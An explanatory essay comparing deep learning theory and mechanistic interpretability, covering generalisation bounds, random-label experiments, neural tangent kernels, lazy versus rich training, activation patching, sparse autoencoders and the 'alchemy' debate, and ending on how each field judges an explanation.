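# Mechanistic interpretability and the theory of deep learning: how two ways of understanding neural networks differ and what they have given each other

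## What are deep learning theory and mechanistic interpretability?

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of what neural networks can represent, how training changes them and why they generalise, meaning why they do well on data outside their training set. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal parts and computations that produce a trained network's behaviour. Both fields exist because engineers write the procedure that trains a network but not the solution that training produces, which consists of millions or billions of numbers with no explanation of why they work.

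### How a network computes and trains

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Each position in a list of activations is a neuron. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness of each pixel and the last holds one score per category. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

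Training needs a loss: a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, for instance the average squared gap between each output and its target. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The weights usually start at small random values.

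A network can reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so researchers hold some data back to test it on. Training error is the network's error on the examples it trained on, and test error is its error on the examples held back. Large networks often have enough weights to memorise the whole training set, yet they tend to have low test error. Much of the theory is an attempt to explain why.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for each token available to it. It then copies a mixture of information from those tokens into the current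 one, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query. Other components, called MLP blocks, then process each token separately. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

### The tools of theory

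A *bound* is a guarantee that some quantity cannot exceed a stated value. Take a learner that picks one rule from a fixed list of N rules after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, whichever rule it picks satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where test error means the error rate on fresh data in general. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 0.022. A rule that gets 5% of the training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 7.2% of new ones wrong. Now treat a neural network as a list of rules, one for each possible setting of its weights. A million weights stored at 32 bits each allow 2 to the power of 32 million settings, and the same formula gives an added term of about 33. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is true and useless.

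An *exactly solvable model* is a network simple enough that a theorist can write down its whole course of training. The standard example is the deep linear network, which *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved for one hidden layer. A two-layer network without nonlinear functions has the output W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the two tables of weights. The product W₂W₁ is a single table, so the extra layer adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network trains because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

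*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the result with a network that takes a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose as input and must output its properties, such as "can move", "can fly" or "has bark". The singular value decomposition, a standard tool from linear algebra, splits the correlations between items and properties into separate "modes", each with a strength s. One strong mode separates animals from plants, while weaker ones separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

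If the inputs are uncorrelated, the initial weights small and suitably aligned, and the steps tiny, each mode evolves independently of the others. Write u for how much of a mode the network has picked up so far. Then

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. Growth is proportional to u itself, so a mode that starts near zero sits there for a long while, then climbs steeply, then levels off as u approaches s. The curve is S-shaped. Starting from a tiny value ε, the mode comes within ε of its full strength after a time of roughly

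t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The network therefore learns strong correlations first. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, it takes about 2.7 units of time to learn a mode of strength 3 and about 6.9 to learn a mode of strength 1. It separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. These stages result from depth, since in a network with a single layer of weights that starts from zero, every mode has covered the same fraction of the distance to its final value at any given moment.

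Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with its nonlinear functions left in, using 32 items with 1,000 properties each. Its learning curves were reasonably close to the formula, though they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Researchers still use the simplified model for a narrower purpose, isolating how depth affects learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a study of nonlinear networks, presents it this way.

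An *infinite-size limit* simplifies the mathematics of a network by treating the network as infinitely large. Physicists do the same with gases. The ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles and still describes a real flask of gas, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which proposes a physics-like "learning mechanics". If a network adds up the contributions of 10,000 neurons in a layer and divides the sum by 100, the square root of 10,000, each contribution has to grow by only 0.01 to raise the output by 1. As the layer gets wider, the change per neuron shrinks towards zero but the output still changes, and the equations of training become linear and solvable. Theorists call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the internal representations adapt to the data.

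An *empirical law* is a regularity that researchers measure first and try to derive later. The best known are the scaling laws for large models, in which test loss falls as a power of the amount of data, the amount of computation or the size of the network. If the exponent for data is 0.1, using ten times as much data multiplies the loss by about 0.79, and using a hundred times as much multiplies it by about 0.63. The curves are regular enough for engineers to plan with, but Simon and colleagues concede that no existing framework reliably predicts the exponents in realistic settings.

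### The tools of interpretability

The basic unit of mechanistic interpretability is the *feature*, a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in a vision model, which responds to images that contain a curve. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require a feature to have a causal effect on what the model does with the concept it represents. The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature. Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than the space has dimensions.

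A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the one that GPT-2 small uses to supply the missing name when a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model favours the right name, Mary, over John 99.3% of the time, by an average of 3.56 logits. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, and its main groups divide the work like this:

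- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has already appeared.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from John.
- Name-mover heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The team checked the last group, the name movers, by simulating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. All three heads put that name among the model's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

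Researchers use several techniques to find such parts, and each provides different evidence. The simplest is *probing*, in which a researcher records activations and trains a small classifier on them to predict some property, such as whether the current word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

*Ablation* tests whether a network uses a component by disabling it and checking whether performance drops. Setting the component's output to zero is crude, since zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the usual average. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but discards the information about which name repeats. Ablation can still mislead. When they disabled the name movers, other heads that are normally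 inactive did the copying instead, so the drop in performance alone would have understated the name movers' importance.

*Activation patching* swaps activations between two runs of the model, so it can target one piece of information and leave the rest alone. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment on how a model recalls where a landmark is:

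1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal activations. This is the clean run, and the right answer is "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. This is the corrupted run, and the model now favours "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrite the output of one component, say one MLP block, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. Let everything downstream compute as normal.
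4. Compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", then repeat for every other component.

The score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 logits in the clean run and trails by 3 in the corrupted run, a gap of 7. If "Paris" leads by 0.5 after the patch, the patch has closed 3.5 of the 7 logits, so the score is 0.5. Both sentences are in English, concern a landmark and ask for a place, so a high score identifies components that handle *which* landmark it is. It doesn't identify components that recognise a question about location, because those do the same thing in both runs.

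*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) describes a larger experiment of this kind, using 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a bigger relative of GPT-2 small, could already complete correctly. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0%. The experimenters added random noise to the initial representation of each sentence's subject, then restored one internal state at a time. Restoring the best single state at the subject's last token brought the average back up to 19.5%. How strongly such results suggest where the model stores its facts depends on how the sentence is altered. Zhang and Nanda patched groups of adjacent MLP layers in the same model and found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise. Across the group sizes they tried, this peak was two to five times as high as when they swapped in a different landmark instead. They suspect that noise produces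 internal states that never occur when the model processes ordinary text.

The direction of the patch also matters. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the clean value goes into the corrupted run, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer. A researcher can also put the corrupted value into the clean run, which tests whether the model needs that component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a toy case to show that the two tests can disagree. Suppose component C gives the right output only if A and B are both correct. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone ruins it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A fixes the output and corrupting A does no harm.

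All of these methods need something to patch or ablate, and heads and neurons are not always the right pieces. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. An encoder might turn those into 6,144 numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder then rebuilds the original 768 by adding up the dictionary directions that are switched on. In the standard version, training minimises

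‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation, z the sparse code and D(z) the reconstruction. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises the total size of the code, and λ sets the balance. A person or another model then reads the texts that switch an item on most strongly and guesses what it stands for. The guess can be wrong, and the dictionary can be wasteful: Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of the items may almost never switch on. They also warn that many of the items that do switch on may have no causal role, which sends the researcher back to ablation and patching.

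### Where each field starts, and who works in it

Both fields try to explain how neural networks do what they do. Networks are unusually open to inspection, because anyone with access to a network and its training run can record every weight, activation and gradient. Theorists usually start from the training rule and ask what it produces, while interpretability researchers usually start from a trained model and ask what it does.

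The deep linear network and the Mary-and-John circuit show what each starting point leaves out. The learning-time formula applies to any dataset with the same correlations, and using it doesn't require inspecting a trained network. But Saxe and colleagues' solution determines the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so researchers can't use it to predict which neuron will represent the difference between animals and plants. Wang and colleagues identified individual attention heads, but only in one trained model. They also found heads that make the correct name less likely, and could only speculate that these help the model hedge to avoid a high loss when it is wrong. Studying only the trained model is a poor way to test that guess, because it is about what training rewards.

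Theory is mostly done in university departments of physics, statistics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience. Simon and colleagues are 14 researchers, mainly from universities such as Berkeley, Harvard, Stanford and New York University, with several at the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute in New York. Interpretability has a more mixed background. Much of its early work appeared on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount, and it developed separately from the academic research already analysing language models. Simon and colleagues associate it closely with the AI company Anthropic and with the AI safety and effective altruism communities, though university groups increasingly do it too. The Mary-and-John study came from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and Berkeley. Barez and colleagues include people at Oxford, MIT, Anthropic and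 the non-profits EleutherAI and LawZero.

Some researchers work in both fields. Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-wrote the Mary-and-John paper and has also used random matrix theory to predict how well networks generalise. Eric Michaud, who co-wrote the learning mechanics proposal, has published a theory of scaling laws as well as work on the features inside language models. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, a co-author of Barez and colleagues' paper, has long argued that researchers should explain a network's internals through its training, an argument that Simon and colleagues take up. Developmental interpretability, a programme associated with Jesse Hoogland and the non-profit Timaeus, is the clearest example of a whole group working in both. It grew out of the interpretability community and uses the mathematics of singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe,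 to study how structure forms inside a network as it trains.

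## What has deep learning theory tried to explain, and why is that disputed?

Deep learning theorists have changed their main question several times. Simon and colleagues trace the field back to the perceptron, a single artificial neuron of the mid-twentieth century, when researchers asked which functions a simple network could represent. Later theorists asked when a rule learned from a limited sample also works on new data, then why gradient descent can train deep networks, and more recently what internal representations training produces. Theorists disagree about which question matters most, partly because serious problems with the standard account of generalisation emerged around 2016.

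### What networks can represent, and when they generalise

The question about representation has a fairly clear answer. Mathematicians have long known that a network with enough hidden neurons can approximate practically any function. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show that, for a finite dataset, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, that comes to 103,072 weights, and the image classifiers they tested had over a million.

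A network that can represent anything can also represent a useless rule that happens to fit the training set. Classical learning theory deals with this by measuring how flexible a whole set of rules is. Counting the rules gives absurd results for neural networks, so theorists turned to subtler measures such as Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of the rules to fit coin flips. Suppose each rule h answers +1 or −1, and let σ₁ … σₙ be fair coin flips of +1 or −1, one for each example. Then

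ℜ = average of [ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

If the best rule typically agrees with 55% of the flips, ℜ is 0.1. If some rule always agrees with all of them, ℜ is 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

test error ≤ training error + ℜ + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

The reasoning is that if the rules are bad at fitting noise, a rule that fits the real labels probably captures a real pattern.

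Zhang and colleagues tested how well networks fit noise. They gave every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, a random label. An Inception network, a common type of image classifier, reached 100% training accuracy on these labels, as it had on the real ones. On test images, the network trained on real labels scored 85.75% and the one trained on random labels scored 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. They used the same settings for both runs, and training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

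For such networks ℜ is close to 1, so the bound allows any test error. No measure that depends only on the network and the training method can explain the difference in test error between the two runs, because both were the same in each. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain it either. With random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the network scored 89.05% on real labels, only about three points more than without them.

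The puzzle itself was older. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) credits Leo Breiman and Peter Bartlett with raising it in the 1990s. But the random-label experiment was simple and hard to argue with, and it sent theorists looking for bounds that would count only the networks gradient descent actually finds. Many of the new bounds used the size of the trained weights and how far they had moved from their starting values. Roughly, their form was

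gap between test and training error ≲ (size of weights × distance moved) / (γ √n)

where γ is the margin, the amount by which the score for the right category beats the next best score.

These bounds should shrink as n grows, but their numerators also depend on n. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. Test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, while the bounds rose in proportion to n^0.68 or faster. With ten times as much data, the error therefore falls by a factor of 2.7, while the bounds grow by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of images.

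Nagarajan and Kolter attributed the weakness of the bounds to the method behind them, uniform convergence, which gives an upper limit on the gap between training and test error that holds for every rule in a set at once. They built cases where this guarantee was nearly worthless even for the smallest possible set, which contains only the rules that the training algorithm outputs on typical datasets.

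The simplest case is a linear classifier for two classes. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which give away the class, and D coordinates of pure noise, where D is much larger than the number of training examples. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its weights on the noise coordinates then equal the sum of the training examples' noise, with each example's noise multiplied by its label. To classify an input, it adds a signal score to a noise score. If D is 1,000 times the number of training examples, the scores in favour of the right class are roughly these:

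- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 1 in either direction, so the classifier is nearly always right.
- On a training input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's own noise.
- On a training input with its noise reversed, the signal contributes 4 and the noise about −32, so the classifier is wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so a dataset of reversed inputs is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it has to exclude the same ones for every rule, and each rule has its own bad dataset. The bound must therefore allow for a rule that gets 100% of some dataset wrong even though its true error is almost zero, so its upper limit on the gap between dataset error and true error is close to 1.

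The effect also occurs in a nonlinear network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained one with 100,000 hidden neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 training points. Yet its ordinary test error kept falling as the training set grew. They conjecture that gradient descent finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny wrinkles around the training points. These wrinkles almost never affect a new input, but they make the bound useless.

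These constructed examples show that a network can generalise well for reasons that uniform convergence bounds cannot capture, even after a theorist has excluded every rule the algorithm would never pick. They don't prove that uniform convergence fails for the networks people use. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open that it could work when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

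### The argument over alchemy

Some theorists were already gloomy by the autumn of 2017. In *Lecture 01* of a Stanford course on deep learning, Donoho, Monajemi and Papyan (2017) showed a slide headed "Theory in Crisis". They complained that theory had mostly taught people to expect failure, for example by suggesting that learning is hopeless when the data has many dimensions, yet deep learning kept succeeding.

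That December, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS, a major machine learning conference, for an earlier paper on random features. The method leaves a layer of random features untrained and fits only a linear rule on top. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy because its practitioners relied on tricks that worked but they barely understood.

In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that by rigour the speech mainly meant "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They wanted researchers to run controlled experiments, as physicists do, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improved. They said that alchemy was not an insult, since alchemists had produced practical results. Rahimi had also meant to praise batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales activations during training, but forgot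 to do so on stage. They withdrew one of their three examples of fragile training after a colleague traced it to a software bug. The random-label paper, which Recht co-wrote, is a good example of the work they were asking for, because it showed that a respected explanation did not work by making one change to the data.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering usually comes before theory. People built telescopes before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. Theorists, he said, prefer simple problems and take up complicated ones only once they become useful.

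LeCun also thought Rahimi's attitude had done damage before. A neural network's loss is not convex, meaning it isn't shaped like a single bowl, so nobody could guarantee that training would find a good solution. By LeCun's account, researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years for this reason and turned to methods with guarantees, even though the networks already worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

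In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi conceded that alchemical methods were important and that "math for math's sake won't help". Rahimi argued that the real problem was teaching, because experienced researchers had built up intuitions from thousands of experiments, while newcomers saw only entire models that worked as if by magic. Rahimi wanted the experts to provide simple experiments and simple theorems that would let other people learn what the experts knew.

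The two agreed much more than their tone suggests. Both thought the field understood too little, and neither wanted to slow down invention. They differed over how much to worry, and over whether the lack of understanding was a fault in the field or a normal stage in its growth. LeCun's historical examples support the second view, but a theorist can't use them to choose which of the many mysteries to work on.

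Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, had a more useful suggestion for that. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, Barak accepted that engineers should not restrict themselves to methods they can analyse. But for someone who wants to understand the terrain and has no particular keys to find, it makes sense to start where the light is good and work outwards. Much of the theory that followed did this. Theorists analysed a version of the neural network that was easy to solve, found out how it differed from real ones, and moved on to a better version. (The word "alchemy" also survived: LeCun later joined a public panel on the question, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning*, which the Princeton theorist Sanjeev Arora convened.)

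### Why gradient descent succeeds: the neural tangent kernel

Very wide networks were easier to analyze. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, set out to explain what gradient descent converges to when the loss is a complicated function of the weights. They tracked the network's outputs instead of its weights, because a typical loss such as squared error is shaped like a single bowl as a function of the outputs.

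Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, and ∇f(x) for the list of numbers that tells how much that output would change if each weight changed slightly. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their lists together entry by entry and adding up the results:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same direction. With squared error and very small steps, the output on any input x changes during training as

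df(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the target for training example xᵢ. Each training example corrects the prediction for x in proportion to the error on that example and to its similarity to x.

This equation holds for any network, but it is normally no easier to solve than the original problem, because K changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays fixed throughout training when the layers are infinitely wide and each layer's sum is divided by the square root of its width. Its value can then be calculated from the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the scale of its initial weights. The training error splits into components that each shrink as e^(−λt), where λ depends on the kernel and the data. After 3 units of time, a component with λ = 1 is down to 5% of its initial size, and one with λ = 0.1 is still at 74%. Every component shrinks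 fastest at the start of training, unlike in the deep linear network, where learning has long plateaus and sudden climbs. If every λ is above zero, the training error goes to zero.

Theorists liked this because it gave them a proof that gradient descent succeeds, an exact formula for the finished network, and a link between a network's architecture and the functions it learns quickly. The formula could also compete on real data. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, 2019) reported an efficient way to calculate the kernel for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. On CIFAR-10, this kernel was 10% more accurate than earlier methods of its type and only 6% less accurate than the matching finite network without batch normalisation and similar extras. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, 2019) found that the kernel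 beat ResNet-34, a standard deep network, by 1 to 3% with small training sets of 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images.

### Lazy and rich training

Real networks learn features, which the kernel leaves out. K stays fixed only if the response of the output to each weight stays as it was at the random start. The activation of each hidden neuron on a given input then barely changes during training, so the network reweights the random features it began with and never learns new ones. An interpretability researcher examining such a network would find no curve detectors or name-mover heads that training had created.

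Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this "lazy" behaviour doesn't come from width as such. It comes from the scale of the output. If a network's output starts near zero and you multiply it by a large number, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the weights hardly move. Chizat and colleagues worked out that training with squared error is lazy when

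κ = (initial error) × (curvature of f) / (slope of f)²

is much less than 1, where slope and curvature describe how the output responds to the weights. For a two-layer network with m hidden neurons whose summed output is multiplied by a factor α, κ is at most of the order of

1/√m + 1/(mα)

If α is 1/√m, both terms are 1/√m, so κ goes to zero as the network gets wider and training must become lazy. If α is 1/m, the second term stays at 1 however wide the network gets, so the features may still change.

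In the earlier example of 10,000 neurons, dividing their sum by 100 meant that each contribution had to grow by only 0.01. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to grow by 1 to have the same effect, so each neuron must change substantially. Dividing by the larger number also makes the output start close to zero, or at exactly zero at infinite width, but training soon changes that.

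To find out which regime good networks are in, Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10 normally, then again with the output scale turned up so far that training became lazy. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. Both lazy networks did worse than a method with fixed random features, which had reached 84.2%. These gaps probably exaggerate the harm from lazy training, since the lazy networks also fit their training data poorly (61.0% and 55.0% training accuracy), which points to a problem with optimisation as well as with frozen features. A specially designed lazy network in Arora's work reached 77.4%, still well short of ordinary training.

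In a smaller experiment, Chizat and colleagues generated data with a "teacher" network of three hidden neurons and trained a larger "student" network to imitate it. The student's neurons turned to line up with the teacher's three directions in the rich regime but barely moved in the lazy regime, where the student fitted the training data without finding those directions. With 100-dimensional inputs, a student with the 1/√m scaling did worse on new data as it got wider, whereas the test error of one with the 1/m scaling stayed near zero.

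Several groups worked out the 1/m limit for two-layer networks in 2018, but extending it to deep networks took longer. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) did so with a mathematical framework called Tensor Programs. The framework's developers had realised by April 2019 that it could handle feature learning, and then wrote three papers reworking its foundations into a form others could use. The same mathematics later let engineers choose settings for large models by tuning small ones.

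*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a forum post by a critic of Simon and colleagues' paper, praises this succession of models for its cumulative progress and for predictions that held up in practice. The critic adds, fairly, that the work doesn't answer Zhang and colleagues or Nagarajan and Kolter. Knowing that a wide network can learn features doesn't explain why those features work on new data.

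### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think the pieces are now good enough to name the theory they belong to. Learning mechanics, as they define it, is a mathematical theory that starts from the basic description of training and predicts the important properties of a network's training process, hidden representations, final weights and performance. The name is an analogy with physics. Forces move an object through space, and gradients move a network through the space of possible weights. They offer five strands of evidence that such a theory is on its way:

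- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks and networks in the lazy regime.
- Limits such as infinite width make large networks tractable and reveal basic distinctions like the one between lazy and rich training.
- Some large-scale measurements follow simple laws. Apart from the scaling laws for test loss, the best example is the "edge of stability". When a network trains on its whole dataset at each step with learning rate η, the steepest curvature of the loss tends to climb to about 2/η and then stay there. In a bowl with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so once c passes 2/η the steps overshoot by more and more.
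- Theorists can separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings an engineer chooses before training. If you double both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, and take half as many steps, training often follows almost the same path.
- Different systems behave alike. Two image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

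Work in all five strands tends to predict the average case rather than bound the worst case. A worst-case bound must cover every possibility, including the reversed datasets in Nagarajan and Kolter's example. An average-case theorist would calculate what happens to a typical new input. In that example, the signal score is 4 and the noise score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier errs on roughly 4 inputs in 100,000. The uniform convergence bound for the same classifier can't rule out a gap of nearly 100% between training and test error.

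That example is an unusually easy case because the distribution of the data is known exactly. The distribution of photographs or text isn't known, so the evidence for learning mechanics there is patchy. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model captures only part of how real networks learn and that nobody has unified these models. They also rely on what they call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinitely large ones. Theorists have not proved this hypothesis or stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say it would be refuted if finite size gave networks a general benefit that nothing else could provide.

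### What else a theory could be about

Many theorists still prefer a guarantee, such as a bound that holds for any source of data, because it doesn't depend on approximations that may break down. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to fail in many small or specially constructed cases. Statistical theorists also have the outline of an answer to the puzzle of generalisation, which is that deep learning has a built-in bias towards simple functions and that having a huge number of weights makes training easy. Simon and colleagues accept both ideas but want to know how training produces the bias, which is a question about dynamics.

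Generalisation may depend on the data as much as on the training. No method can generalise on completely arbitrary data (the no-free-lunch theorem), so deep learning must exploit something that real datasets have in common. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this, because they used the same network and algorithm in both runs and only changing the labels affected whether the network generalised. Researchers have found some candidates for the common structure. For instance, word frequencies follow a power law in many languages, and images and text are both built from parts that contain smaller parts. Simon and colleagues suggest that if trained networks mainly reflect the structure of their data, people who study networks may really be studying the data.

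Supporters of singular learning theory look instead at the shape of the loss around a solution. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more of these settings, so they take up more of the space of possible weights. Readers of the forum post disagreed about how much this explains. The theory describes Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that changes with the data, and gradient descent is a different procedure. Even a defender of the theory there agreed that it shows why very large models *need not* generalise badly, which is a weaker claim than explaining why they generalise well.

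Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, rejects the premise that generalisation ever needed a new theory. Wilson's main tool is a small change to the classical bound for a list of rules. Instead of treating all rules equally, give each rule h a weight P(h) before looking at the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

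test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P can instead give more weight to rules with short descriptions. If a trained network fits in a file of C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then about 0.69 × C, and the number of weights no longer matters. With 50,000 training images, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has an added term of about 0.24.

The random-label experiment is consistent with this bound. Anyone with the training images could run the network to recover its labels, so a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't be compressed to much less than the size of the labels themselves, about 166,000 bits. That makes the added term about 1.07, so the bound correctly guarantees nothing about the error rate, which can't exceed 1. For real labels, the bound can be quite informative. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with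 millions of weights.

Wilson also shows the supposedly mysterious behaviour in a much simpler model, a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a heavier penalty on higher powers. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson concludes that a model can be as flexible as you like, provided it is biased towards simple solutions when several fit.

This is a strong reply to the claim that classical theory *can't* tell a network that has learned from one that has memorised, but a weaker reply to Nagarajan and Kolter. They agree that deleting the noise weights from their linear classifier would give a good bound, but that bound would apply to a different classifier. Similarly, a bound based on file size applies to the network that the file reproduces, which may differ slightly from the one that training produced.

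Researchers also disagree about whether training dynamics matter. Wilson argues that solutions that generalise vastly outnumber those that don't, so almost any method that reaches a low loss will find one that generalises. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the data, and the resulting networks generalised comparably to ones trained by gradient descent. If that holds for large networks, explaining generalisation may not require a detailed mechanics of training. But guessing weights is infeasible for large networks, so the claim is hard to test where it matters most. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks are more compressible.

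Even if Wilson is right about generalisation, that doesn't settle what networks represent, and Wilson lists representation learning among the things that do set deep learning apart. A compression bound depends only on a network's training error, the size of its file and the number of examples. Two networks that match on all three get the same guarantee, even if one has learned to detect curves and the other reaches the same answers in an entirely different way.

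## What does each field accept as an explanation?

A compression bound may satisfy a theorist who wants to know why an image classifier works on new images, but an interpretability researcher would still want to know what the classifier computes.

### Standards of evidence

The fields differ on five main points:

| | Deep learning theory | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A training process and the networks it tends to produce | One trained network |
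| Quantity | Aggregate statistics, such as average test loss | Named components, such as an attention head |
| Data | Mostly idealised distributions | Natural text and images, often from narrow templates |
| Test | A theorem, or a numerical prediction that matches measurements | An intervention that changes the network's behaviour as expected |
| Tolerated failure | Errors about individual networks and unusual cases | Large unexplained areas, and findings that may not hold for other inputs or models |

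There are exceptions, since theorists measure scaling laws on real text and interpretability researchers sometimes dissect toy networks. But a result that researchers in one field accept as an explanation often doesn't count as one in the other.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, identify causes and be falsifiable. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), specifies that the causes should form a continuous chain of steps, which excludes correlations and general laws. By that standard, neither a scaling law nor the learning-time formula for deep linear networks is a mechanistic explanation, though both are among the best results in deep learning theory.

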